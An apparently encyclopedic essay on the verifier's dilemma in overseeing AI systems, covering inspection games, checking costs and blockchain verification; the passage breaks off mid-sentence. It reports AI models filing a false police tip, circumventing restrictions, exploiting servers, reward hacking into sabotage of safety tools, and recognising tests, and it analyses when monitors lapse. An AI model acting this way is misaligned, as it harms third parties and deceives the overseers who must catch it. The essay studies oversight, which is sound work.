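# The verifier's dilemma when monitoring AI systems that rarely misbehave

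## Why rare violations discourage checking

The verifier's dilemma is an incentive problem that arises when one party has to pay to check another's work. Checking is not worth the expense when nobody cheats, but without any checks the other party can profit by cheating. The name comes from blockchain research, and *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) traces it to a 2015 paper by Luu and colleagues. Anyone who oversees an AI system that almost always behaves well has the same problem. Nearly every check finds nothing wrong but still takes money and attention, so whoever pays for the checks has a constant reason to do fewer, and with fewer checks the rare misbehaviour can go unnoticed.

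One such case occurred on the night of 18 July 2026, during an automated test of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast model from the AI company Anthropic. The model had to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, and the model filled in its tip form. It wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street where the homicide occurred. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the website contained no description of a perpetrator.

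Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Until then the police had not known about the tip, which had gone to spam and never reached the homicide investigators, but the department still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) grouped the case with others in which Claude had, for example, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. The company called the real-world impact of all of them "minimal". It nevertheless turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

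### Violations, checks and prevalence

A *violation* is an action by the monitored system that its overseer would have stopped or corrected had they seen it, whether or not it broke the instructions. According to Anthropic, quoted by ABC News, the instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things or sending anything destructive, but did not forbid filling in forms. The false tip arguably broke none of those rules, but it was still a violation because an overseer would have stopped it.

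A *check* uses resources to examine one action or output for a violation, and the *monitor* is the person or program that carries it out. A check can miss a violation, and the *detection probability*, d, is the chance that a check of a violation detects it. A check can also raise a *false alarm*, which is a report of a violation where there was none. *Prevalence* is the share of examined items that are violations. If the monitor examines actions at random, prevalence will on average equal q, the chance that any given action is a violation. If the monitor picks out suspicious actions, prevalence should be higher.

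Violations can be extremely rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes more serious events, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts (the logs of what a model did) found three incidents. In August the company found a fourth, from January, in a batch of transcripts that the scan had left out. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, filtered them for signs of internet access, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that remained. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is one incident for every 120 million transcripts searched, or one for every 2.3 million reviewed.

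The January incident went unnoticed because nobody had included its transcript in the first scan, so a better detector would not have helped. Distinguishing d, the chance that a check catches a violation, from p, the chance that an action is checked at all, helps an overseer avoid spending heavily to raise one when the other is the problem.

### The break-even rule

Let c be the cost of one check and L the loss from an undetected violation. A check of a randomly chosen action meets a violation with probability q, detects it with probability d, and then saves L. Its expected saving is therefore q × d × L. The check pays for itself only if

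qdL > c, or equivalently q > c/(dL).

The quantity c/(dL) is the *break-even rate*. Suppose a check costs 2, an undetected violation costs 1,000, and a check has an 80% chance of detecting a violation if one is present. The break-even rate is 2/(0.8 × 1,000) = 0.25%, or one violation in every 400 actions. The totals for 10,000 actions are as follows.

| Violation rate | Violations | Loss with no checks | Cost of checking everything | Loss from missed violations | Total with checks |
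|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.25% | 25 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 22,000 |

Checking everything cuts the total cost by more than half when the violation rate is 1%, but more than doubles it when the rate is 0.1%. The checks still detect eight violations out of ten at the lower rate, but there are fewer violations to find.

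False alarms raise the break-even rate because someone has to investigate them. If one check in a hundred raises a false alarm and each false alarm costs 50 to investigate, the average cost of a check rises to about 2.5 and the break-even rate to 0.31%.

W. Edwards Deming proposed a version of this rule for factories in 1986. Baudin (2017) gives the threshold as the cost of inspecting one piece divided by the cost of accepting a defective one, which is c/(dL) with perfect detection. A factory should inspect every piece if the defect rate is above this threshold and none if it is below. This is because a constant defect rate makes each piece equally risky, so if inspecting one is worthwhile, inspecting them all is too. The rule requires a known defect rate, however. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* describes taking it from a control chart, a running record of measured defects.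 An overseer who stops checking altogether also stops learning q, and has to trust that the last measurement still holds.

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) reaches much the same rule for AI reasoning. In its model, the overseer first gets a score from a fallible check that uses few resources, then accepts the answer, rejects it, or runs a strong check. As the score rises, the expected loss from accepting falls and the expected loss from rejecting rises, while the strong check uses the same resources throughout. The strong check is therefore the best choice only between two thresholds. Above the upper one, an error is so unlikely that accepting the answer without further checking is better than spending resources on the strong check.

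All of this depends on c, which varies widely between kinds of work. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on the use of AI in regulated firms, considers what follows if the cost of checking limits deployment more than the frequency of errors does. A tool is worth using even if people review everything when checking an output costs much less than producing it, as when a program extracts fields from a document, but not when checking costs nearly as much as making the decision oneself.

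A check saves only the part of the loss that detection can still prevent, so timing matters too. Finding the Philadelphia tip in September could not unsend it, though it could lead to changes that prevent the next one. A check that runs before the action takes effect can save far more. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such check, a classifier that watches for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly getting online. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

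### How checking undermines itself

So far q has been a given. In the verifier's dilemma it responds to the checking, and this produces a loop:

1. Checking lowers the number of violations.
2. With few violations left to find, the checks look wasteful.
3. The overseer cuts the checks.
4. Violations become safe again, and their number climbs.

Step 3 doesn't require a formal decision. A reviewer who keeps clicking "approve" without reading has cut the checks, just as a manager who cancels the budget has.

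Using the table's figures, suppose the violation rate is 0.1% with checks and would be 1% without them. The overseer sees the 0.1% rate, calculates that checking costs 22,000 per 10,000 actions and not checking costs 10,000, and stops checking. The cost then rises to 100,000. The overseer wrongly assumed that the rate would stay at 0.1% without checks, and should have compared 22,000 with 100,000.

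An overseer who knows this and firmly believes in the policy can still conclude, each time, that the check is not worth the money. At a violation rate of 0.1%, each check costs 2 and saves 0.8 on average. Deterrence comes from the general expectation of checks, and skipping any single check barely changes that expectation.

If the overseer and the monitored party adjust to each other, they may settle into a *mixed equilibrium*, in which each randomises its behaviour so that the other has no reason to change. The overseer keeps checking some of the time, and the monitored party keeps committing violations some of the time.

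### Three kinds of rare violation

Whether an AI system adjusts in this way depends on why it commits violations. Some faults occur at a fixed rate whatever the overseer does. Some tendencies grow or shrink in training depending on what the developers catch. Other behaviour depends on whether the system expects to be observed. Any of the three can produce the same low q, so what a low q implies depends on which one produced it.

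**Fixed-rate faults.** These most likely come from a finished model that no longer learns and does the same sort of work every day. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring of its model Mythos Preview, which found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions (single responses) and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. These measured rates may not be fixed, but if they are, the break-even rule gives the smallest loss per violation, L, at which checking is worthwhile. With c at 2 and d at 0.8, L must be at least 25,000 at a violation rate of 0.01% and at least 1.25 million at a rate of 0.0002%.

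If the loss is smaller than that, not checking can be the right choice. The loop never starts, because checks do not lower the violation rate and there is nobody to deter. Spending 2 to save 0.8 then wastes money that would do more good elsewhere.

The exception is an overseer who has underestimated L, which is easy to do when most violations are trivial and a few are very bad. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 violations cause a loss of 100 each, and the remaining one causes a loss of 10 million. The average loss is about 10,100. An overseer who has seen 50 violations has a 95% chance of having seen only the small ones, and would then reasonably estimate L at 100. That estimate gives a break-even violation rate of 2.5%, but the true break-even rate is about 0.025%. At any violation rate between those two figures, the overseer will skip checks that are worth making. The Philadelphia tip, which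 did little harm because it went to spam, could mislead an overseer in the same way.

A check is worth more than the single violation it stops when training can change the tendency behind that violation. Most of the behaviours in Anthropic's October report were forms of what the company calls "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic was changing its training to make this less likely, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). This was a statement of intent, not evidence that the change works, but it shows how detecting a violation can lower the rate of later ones.

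Training can also make violations more common. If it rewards finished tasks and nobody notices that the model finished one by getting round a restriction, the workaround earns the reward and becomes more likely. This can happen without the model planning it or being aware that anyone might be checking. The model may also begin to misbehave in other ways. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports on a November 2025 Anthropic paper about reward hacking, which means collecting the reward in training without doing the task as intended. An experimental model trained on real coding environments began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or instructed it to do either.

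When a model's tendency to misbehave is formed in training, the effect of reduced checking on that tendency appears only as new models are trained. A developer who cuts back on checks may see no change in the current model and face the consequences in the next one, after the decision has seemed sound for months.

Behaviour that depends on being watched is the closest match to the cheat in the verifier's dilemma, but the evidence for it is less direct. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) covers the model that later wrote to the Philadelphia police. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes at length, it describes scenarios meant to tempt the model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for financial crimes. In all three, the model often said that it thought it was being tested. Anthropic chose not to report the full results because it did not trust them to represent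 what the model would do in a real situation of that sort.

A model that can recognise a test could behave differently when it is not being tested. That ability does not prove that Haiku 4.5 does so, and the false tip is not evidence that it does. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* treats context-dependent misalignment (harmful tendencies that show only in some circumstances) as a separate category and rates the expected harm from severe, undiscovered cases as low. One limitation it lists for that assessment is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

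If a system does behave this way, its overseer cannot infer the violation rate when it is unobserved from the rate measured under obvious observation. The overseer in the earlier example had an accurate figure, though for a different situation, and would have seen the violations increase once somebody checked again. A system that can tell when it is being observed may show as few violations in the second check as in the first.

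## The inspection game

An *inspection game* models two parties, one deciding whether to break a rule and the other deciding whether to spend resources on a check. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to work on arms control and disarmament in the 1960s and describes its spread to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. The game also fits an AI system and its overseer, as long as the system's behaviour responds to checking.

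### Why nothing stays fixed

Suppose an AI system chooses whether to comply or violate, and its overseer chooses whether to check, each without knowing the other's choice. An undetected violation gives the system a gain, b. If a check catches the violation, the system does not get b and receives a penalty, P. For a model in training, b might be the reward for finishing a task by a forbidden shortcut, and P the negative reward when a grader detects the shortcut.

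Let b be 10 and P be 90. As before, a check costs the overseer 2, an undetected violation costs it 1,000, and a check detects a violation 80% of the time. The average payoffs are then as follows.

| | System complies | System violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer checks** | Overseer −2, system 0 | Overseer −202, system −70 |
| **Overseer skips the check** | Overseer 0, system 0 | Overseer −1,000, system +10 |

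In the top right cell, the overseer loses 2 by checking and still has a 20% chance of losing another 1,000, for an average loss of 202. The system has a 20% chance of gaining 10 and an 80% chance of losing 90, for an average payoff of −70.

No cell in this table is stable. If the system always complies, the overseer loses 2 by checking and gains nothing, so it does better by skipping the check. Once the overseer skips, the system does better by violating, because it gets 10 instead of 0. The overseer then loses 1,000 per violation, so it goes back to checking. Under constant checking, the system gets −70 for a violation, so it goes back to complying, and the cycle repeats.

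### The mixed equilibrium

A pair of probabilities can be stable where a pair of fixed choices cannot. The overseer has a reason to randomise only if checking and skipping cost the same on average, since otherwise the cheaper option would be better every time. That happens when the violation rate equals the break-even rate:

q* = c/(dL).

The same reasoning applies to the system. A violation meets a check with probability p, and the check catches it with probability d. The system therefore keeps b with probability 1 − pd and pays P with probability pd, which comes to b − pd(b + P) on average. Complying brings 0, so the system is indifferent when

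p* = b/(d(b + P)).

With the figures above, q* is 2/(0.8 × 1,000) = 0.25% and p* is 10/(0.8 × 100) = 12.5%. The system violates once in 400 actions, and the overseer checks one action in eight. (This requires a check that can be worth making at all, so dL must exceed c, and a penalty that can bite, so d(b + P) must exceed b. If the penalty is too small, the system violates even under constant checking.)

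In the inspection game, the violation rate settles at the break-even rate, because a higher rate would lead to more checks and a lower rate would lead to fewer. A factory's defect rate, by contrast, can be well above or below the break-even rate.

This is hard to see from the overseer's losses. At the equilibrium, the overseer loses 2.5 per action, with 0.25 going to checks and 2.25 coming from the nine in ten violations that go undetected. The overseer would also lose 2.5 per action by never checking, as long as the system kept its violation rate at 0.25%. Only one check in 500 finds a violation. But if the overseer stopped checking and the system adjusted, the system would violate every time and the overseer would lose 1,000 per action.

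*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) models fare dodging on public transport, using real fares. A passenger either buys a ticket or dodges the fare, and the transport operator either checks or does not. In equilibrium, the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine, and the share of dodgers equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, so the fines exactly cover the cost of checking. Munich's figures roughly fitted the formula for the checking rate, but the inspectors did not break even. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that they brought in only about half of what they cost.

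One reason Avenhaus gives is that the checks were not purely random, and habitual dodgers often recognised the inspectors before the inspectors could check them. An AI system that can recognise a test is in much the same position. The formula for p* assumes that the violator cannot tell which actions the overseer will check. If it can, the overall checking rate hardly matters, because the actions that look unobserved may almost never be checked.

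### The paradox of penalties

A harsher penalty would not lower the equilibrium violation rate of 0.25%, because P does not appear in the formula for q*. Raising P from 90 to 190 instead lowers p* to 10/(0.8 × 200) = 6.25%. The harsher penalty makes violations less attractive at first, but the overseer then finds fewer of them and cuts the checks until violating is as attractive as it was before.

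How often the system violates depends on the resources each check takes and what the overseer stands to lose, while how often the overseer checks depends on what the system stands to gain and lose. The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument about crime, and Rauhut (2006), in *Crime and Punishment*, quotes his conclusion: "Penalty has no impact on crime".

| Change | Violation rate | Checking rate | Overseer's loss per action |
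|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 12.5% | 2.5 |
| Penalty of 190 instead of 90 | 0.25% | 6.25% | 2.5 |
| Check costs 1 instead of 2 | 0.125% | 12.5% | 1.25 |
| Check detects every violation | 0.2% | 10% | 2 |
| Undetected violation costs 10,000 | 0.025% | 12.5% | 2.5 |

A cheaper or more accurate check does lower the violation rate, because it makes the overseer willing to keep checking when violations are rarer. It also lowers the overseer's total loss, which is c/d. In the last row, making violations ten times as harmful also makes them ten times as rare, so the overseer's average loss does not change.

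Penalties can even backfire if the overseer delegates the monitoring. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models an authority that sees how many offenders its monitor catches, but not how hard the monitor looked or how many offenders there were. In that model, a higher expected punishment can reduce deterrence because it lowers the maximum effort the authority can get from the monitor.

### Announcing the checks in advance

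The results so far assume that the overseer decides separately whether each check is worth making. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (Maschler, 1966) instead lets the inspector announce a checking rate in advance. The other party can hardly announce that it will sometimes break the rule, because it has already promised to obey it. *Commitment* means that the overseer binds itself to an announced rate and keeps to it even when it expects no violations. The technical literature calls this inspector leadership.

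Suppose the overseer commits to checking 13% of actions. A violation then brings the system 10 − 0.13 × 80 = −0.4 on average, so the system does better by always complying. The overseer loses 0.26 per action to checking and nothing to violations. At the lowest rate that deters violations, just above 12.5%, the loss is about 0.25, a tenth of the 2.5 that the overseer loses in the mixed equilibrium. The overseer checks about as often in both cases, so the reduction comes entirely from the system's compliance.

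At exactly 12.5%, the system is indifferent between complying and violating, so it has no reason to prefer compliance. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, answers that the inspector could always raise the rate slightly to make compliance the better choice. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) is more cautious and judges an auditing policy by the worst equilibrium it allows. Caution seems wise here, because the threshold is sharp and the overseer has to guess the system's gain, b. If b is 20 rather than 10, deterrence requires a rate of 22.7%. At 13%, the system would then violate every time, and the overseer would lose nearly 900 per action.

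Commitment also makes penalties useful again. With P at 190, the overseer can deter violations by checking just over 6.25% of actions, which halves the cost. But the overseer can always do better by raising the penalty further and checking less. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) considers an organisation that delegates work to an AI agent and commits to inspecting, say, 10% of the code modules that pass a first evaluation. The organisation can always lower its expected payment by inspecting less and paying more for inspected outcomes, so no policy is optimal. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) reaches a similar result for penalties, in which a firm that suffers no harm from false accusations pushes the checking rate towards zero and the penalty towards infinity.

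A developer has limited scope to replace frequent checks with harsher penalties for an AI system, because it can do little beyond retraining or withdrawing the system. The developer would also learn very little about what the system is doing from very rare checks.

The promise to check is hardest to keep once it has worked. At a 13% checking rate the violations stop, and after that every check costs 2 and finds nothing. An overseer who quietly stopped checking would save 0.26 per action, and nothing bad would happen until the system's behaviour changed in response. If the system comes to expect this, the announcement no longer deters it. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* argues formally that when audits are hidden or not binding, agents respond to the audit rate they believe in, which may be lower than the real one, and the situation becomes an inspection game again.

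The overseer therefore needs some way to make the promise binding. Von Stengel describes a "roulette wheel", a randomising device with a verifiable probability that decides each time whether to inspect. For an AI system, this could be a program that selects actions for checking and keeps a log outsiders can use to count the checks. Whoever controls the budget could then save money only by openly breaking the rule. Von Stengel also considers an inspector with a fixed number of inspections to spread over time. The inspected party complies as long as inspections remain, then violates in each remaining period until it has made all the violations it intended, so a checking budget stops deterring violations once it has visibly run out.

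### What false alarms add

False alarms can also make compliance unstable, even when inspections cost nothing. Avenhaus models a state that has signed an arms control treaty and leaves out the cost of inspection. Without false alarms, compliance is stable as long as inspections miss few enough violations, because the inspector has no reason to stop inspecting. He then adds false alarms that hurt both sides. Inspecting a compliant state now produces only occasional false alarms, so the inspector does better by not inspecting, and compliance is no longer stable. An overseer of AI systems can face the same problem with an automated monitor that costs almost nothing to run, if people have to deal with its alerts.

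In the AI example, false alarms raise the equilibrium violation rate just as they raised the break-even rate. They weaken deterrence as well if the system pays the penalty for a false alarm, because complying no longer keeps it safe. Let α be the chance that a check of a compliant action raises a false alarm. The checking rate needed for deterrence becomes

p = b/(d(b + P) − αP).

A false alarm rate of 1% raises the share of actions the overseer has to check only from 12.5% to 12.6%. A rate of 20% raises it to 16.1%.

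Announcing the procedure helps here too. In Avenhaus's version, the inspector always inspects, but chooses how sensitive the test is and announces it credibly. A more sensitive test misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms. The inspector chooses the lowest sensitivity at which the state does at least as well by complying as by violating, since going higher would add false alarms without any further benefit. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, extend this to a series of inspections and note that under various international safeguards systems the inspected party is already told what the procedure will be.

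### What people do in the laboratory

*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) reports a test of the paradox of penalties on 196 people. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) describes the design and analyses the same data. The participants first earned money in a quiz. Half could then steal from each other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10, and the other half were inspectors. An inspection cost 5 points and paid 10 if it caught a thief. Everyone kept the same role for 30 rounds but met new people in each round. Some groups played the first 15 rounds with a 6-point penalty for caught thieves and the last 15 with a 25-point penalty, and the other groups played them in the reverse order.

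In theory, the theft rate should have stayed at 50% throughout, because that is the inspector's cost divided by the reward. The inspection rate should have fallen from 83% to 20% when the penalty went up. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the round averages.

| Penalty | Thefts in theory | Thefts observed | Inspections in theory | Inspections observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, played first | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
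| 25, played second | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| 25, played first | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |
| 6, played second | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |

More severe punishment reduced inspection, but by much less than the theory predicts. It also reduced theft, which in theory should not have changed. In the statistical model in Rauhut's slides, the severe penalty lowered thefts by 21 percentage points and inspections by 15. These results cover only 15 rounds.

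Rauhut and Junker attribute this to limits on people's reasoning. They simulated players whose decisions were partly random, and the results best matched those of real players when about half of each decision was noise. Noise pulls the inspection rate towards 50% whatever the penalty. Inspectors therefore inspect too little when the penalty is mild, which leads to more theft, and too much when it is severe, which leads to less.

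It is less clear whether the deterrent effect would last. Rauhut found that people learn only slowly in these games, so the inspectors might have cut back further if they had played on. The experiment also differs greatly from the verifier's dilemma in how often people misbehaved. About half of the potential thieves stole in any given round, so inspectors got constant feedback, yet they still adjusted slowly. An overseer who finds one violation in 500 checks would take far longer to notice that the rate had changed.

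*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared fines with bonuses. According to *Bankers, beware*, a Nottingham School of Economics briefing on the research, more than 100 volunteers played employers, who chose whether to inspect, and workers, who chose between high and low effort. In some treatments an inspected worker paid a fine for low effort, and in others received a bonus for high effort. Fines cut shirking almost by half compared with a version that had neither. With bonuses, employers inspected less often, because an inspection could require them to pay, and workers shirked slightly more. Joint earnings were almost 19% higher with fines than with bonuses.

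Nosenzo and colleagues report that standard theory predicts that fines will work in their game, so this result is not evidence against the paradox of penalties. In a mixed equilibrium, a fine can work only if it changes what an inspection is worth to the *employer*, for example because the employer collects it. A bonus that the employer has to pay has the opposite effect, because it makes inspecting more expensive. An overseer gains no money by penalising an AI system, so Rauhut's game is the closer match to AI monitoring.

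### When the human and the AI share a reward

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) also gives an AI and a human two choices each, but in its main version their interests don't conflict because both receive the same reward. The AI can "play", meaning that it acts on its own, or "ask", while the human simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can correct the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and the human oversees. The shared reward falls when an unsafe action goes through, and falls a little whenever the AI asks or the human oversees.

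The researchers tested this on a small grid that an AI had learned to cross before they added three patches of lava, all on its route. They kept the AI's original behavior fixed and trained two programs on top of it. One chose whether the AI would play or ask, and the other chose whether a simulated human would oversee it. The simulated human knew which moves were dangerous but not which were useful, and corrected the AI by picking a safe move at random. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. The two programs started by asking and overseeing about half the time and ended at 28.2%, mostly near the lava.

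The assumption of a shared reward removes the conflict between the overseer and the system. In the payoff table above, that conflict came from the bottom right cell, where the overseer lost 1,000 from an unchecked violation and the system gained 10. If the system also lost 1,000 there, it would have no reason to violate when nobody was checking, and "comply, skip the check" would be stable. The AI on the grid gained nothing by walking into lava, and did so because it had never learned to avoid it.

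Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, the AI cannot benefit from acting more independently if doing so leaves the human worse off. They call this "straightforward" when the two share a reward, since their interests are then the same by definition. They also prove a weaker version for rewards that differ slightly, but its guarantee weakens quickly as the rewards diverge. If each side's reward can differ from the shared one by up to 1 per step, and both discount the future by 1% per step, the human's total could still fall by as much as 400.

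The rules offer little protection if the AI does gain from violations, because the human cannot override it when it plays. This is a deliberate choice, made to study what makes an AI defer when nobody can force it to. The game can help people design an AI that asks at the right moments, but it includes no way to catch an AI that would rather not ask.

Oversight can fail even when an AI and its overseer really do share a reward. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that is about to make a fast grab from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show that the shelf bracket is failing, but its operator cannot see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. A safe grab gains both of them 430 and a hazardous one loses them 840, so the operator expects a gain of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve the grab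 if asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and would not change the decision, so the robot does not ask, and the stack will probably fall.

In this example, the operator would step in only if she thought the chance of a hazard was above about 34%. The rarer hazards are, the more readily she approves a request, even though nobody is cheating and overseeing doesn't itself reduce her payoff. This failure disappears if she treats the request itself as evidence that something is wrong.

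### Is an AI system a player at all?

The inspection game assumes that software has gains, losses and a strategy. That assumption is wrong for faults that occur at a fixed rate, and the break-even rule is enough for them.

For systems that do respond to checking, the players can reach the mixed equilibrium on average without foresight or any theory of their opponent. Rauhut and Junker also simulated players who had no noise in their decisions and didn't know anyone else's payoffs. These players counted how often they had met an inspection or a theft and did whatever would have had the highest payoff against that record. Their average rates still matched the mixed equilibrium, though with large swings around it.

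Training can play a similar role. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the inspection game to a model that answers questions and a second model that audits it. They say a model has an "incentive" towards a behaviour only when the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, and they do not assume that the model reasons about rewards. b and P then describe what training reinforces. They also find that, in general, the two models would not settle into the mixed equilibrium, which fits the swings in the simulation. The equilibrium rates are therefore better read as long-run averages than as forecasts for a given month.

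The player being inspected may also be a person. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim and Choo, 2026) treats AI oversight as a game in which the overseer moves first. The attackers include malicious actors, contributors who tamper with training data, and worst-case failures of the model itself. Someone who poisons a dataset has gains and losses in the ordinary sense and can find out how often anyone checks.

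The objection applies most strongly to commitment. A government that signs a treaty can read the inspection rules and decide to comply, but a model in training is shaped by the penalties that checks actually produce, which an announcement alone does not change. If a developer announces a checking rate of 13% but checks only 5% of actions, violating still has an average payoff of 10 − 0.05 × 80 = 6, and training will reinforce it. A deployed model that no longer learns will not respond to the real rate either, unless it has information about the checks and its training has made it act on such information.

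## The verifier's dilemma in blockchains

A blockchain is a public record of transactions that no single organisation maintains. Computers called miners gather new transactions into blocks and race to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power. The winner adds its block to the chain and receives new coins plus the block's transaction fees. The other miners should then check the block and, if it is valid, race to add the next one on top of it. Nobody pays them for this check, and a miner that spends three seconds on it starts on the next puzzle three seconds behind a rival that skips it.

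Checking an ordinary payment is quick. But Ethereum, a blockchain launched in 2015, also lets transactions run programs called smart contracts, and a miner checks a program's result by running the program again.

### Two attacks, one on each choice

Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015), in *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer*, made the original argument, which runs as follows:

1. The fee for a transaction goes to the miner who adds it to the chain, while all the other miners have to check it for nothing.
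2. Miners will do this as long as a check takes very little work. Luu and colleagues assume a small threshold of effort below which miners check correctly without a reward.
3. Above that threshold, a miner who checks falls behind in the race.
4. A miner who doesn't check may build on an invalid block, and any miners who did check will reject everything built on top of it.

An attacker can exploit miners whether or not they check. Against miners who check, it can publish transactions that take a long time to run. Ethereum charges for each step of a program, which should make this expensive, but an attacker who is also a miner can put the slow transaction in its own block and pay the fee to itself. It then starts on the next puzzle while its rivals are still checking. Bitcoin has a version of this problem. According to *Slow Block Validation Attacks*, the risk that a miner will publish blocks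 designed to be slow to check is one of many reasons developers have given for keeping blocks small. The 2023 paper *Speculative Denial-of-Service Attacks in Ethereum* points out another gap in Ethereum's fees: senders pay only for transactions that make it into a block, but a miner may have to run a transaction to find out whether it belongs there.

If miners don't check results, the attacker can submit a false one. Suppose a smart contract offers a reward for the answer to a hard calculation. The attacker submits a wrong answer, the miners accept it without running the calculation, and the contract pays out. The first attack makes this one easier, because slow transactions give miners a reason to stop checking.

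*How to verify computation with a rational network* (Jain, Saxena et al., 2016) adds that a miner's best choice depends on what the other miners do. In the inspection game, the overseer's loss from an undetected violation, L, was fixed, but a miner loses its reward only if other miners reject the block it built on. Skipping verification is therefore risky when most of the others check. When none of them do, the whole network can agree on a wrong answer, because a miner loses nothing directly by building on a false result and may end up on a branch that nobody else extends if it refuses.

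Luu and colleagues proposed splitting a complicated calculation into small transactions spread over many blocks, so each check stays below the threshold. This lowers c, the cost of a check, but doesn't change the miners' incentives.

### The Bitcoin fork of July 2015

Bitcoin ran into the problem that July, while the paper was under review. Truebit, the company Teutsch founded, reports that the reviews initially included a "strong reject" and that these events persuaded the reviewers to accept the paper.

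In 2015, Bitcoin was tightening its rules on the format of digital signatures. Once 95% of recent blocks signalled support for the change, upgraded miners would reject blocks of the old version. The network passed that mark early on 4 July, and soon afterwards a small miner that had not upgraded produced an invalid block. This was expected, and the upgraded miners should have ignored the block. But miners with roughly half of the network's computing power were not fully checking blocks, and they built on the invalid one, which split the chain in two (a "fork").

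The invalid branch grew to six blocks in an hour and 40 minutes. According to Bitcoin Wiki's *July 2015 chain forks*, BTC Nuggets mined the first block, F2Pool the next two, AntPool the fourth, and F2Pool the last two. F2Pool and AntPool were large mining pools, in which many miners share their rewards. The last five blocks contained no transactions apart from the miner's own reward. Miners who had not read the previous block would be expected to leave out other transactions, because they could not tell which ones it already included. A second fork, of three blocks, followed the next evening.

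The miners who skipped the checks had signalled that they would enforce the new rule, but nothing bound them to do so. Their signal was therefore not a commitment in the sense used in the inspection game.

Todd (2015) explained on the Bitcoin developers' mailing list that day why miners had skipped verification. Blocks take time to travel across the network, so miners had modified their software to start mining on the longest chain they knew of before verifying it. This saved between a few seconds and tens of seconds per block, which mattered because profit margins were thin. A block that broke the new rule triggered this fork, but Todd thought any invalid block would have done the same.

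CoinDesk (2015) reported an estimate that the miners lost about $50,000 in income. It also named F2Pool as the pool that started the fork, though the wiki's list puts BTC Nuggets first. Nobody spent the same coins twice during the first fork, but some wallet software showed unconfirmed payments as confirmed, and its users had to wait for 30 more blocks than usual before trusting a payment.

Skipping the checks may still have been profitable. Bitcoin produces a block about every ten minutes, so half of the network finds about 72 a day. If skipping saved that half ten seconds per block, it would gain about 0.6 blocks a day at the expense of the miners who checked. The five blocks that F2Pool and AntPool lost on 4 July would cancel out only eight or nine days of gains. An accident this rare doesn't make checking worthwhile for the miner, even though it misleads thousands of other people.

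An attacker could also set such a trap on purpose. *Leveraging the Verifier's Dilemma to Double Spend in Bitcoin*, by Cao, Decouchant and Yu, describes an attacker who keeps a private chain and releases only the headers of its blocks. Profit-driven miners start building on these headers and stop doing useful work on the public chain.

### How much a miner gains by not checking

Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma*, measured the incentive to skip verification. They collected about 324,000 real smart-contract transactions, timed 200 runs of each on a desktop computer and fed the times into a simulator of the Ethereum network. In the basic set-up, ten miners had equal computing power, and all but one checked every block they received. The remaining miner checked nothing. Each simulation covered three days of mining,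 with 100 runs for each setting.

The result depends mostly on how much computation fits into a block. Ethereum measures computation in units called gas, and the limit at the time was about 8 million per block. Checking a full block took 0.23 seconds on average at that limit and 3.18 seconds at a limit of 128 million.

A rough calculation shows what this does to the race. At the higher limit, each of the nine checkers stops for 3.18 seconds after every block that someone else has mined. That is nine blocks in ten, so the average is about 2.9 seconds per block. With a new block every 12.42 seconds, the checkers spend about 77% of their time mining, while the tenth miner spends all of it. The tenth miner's share of the rewards rises from 10% to

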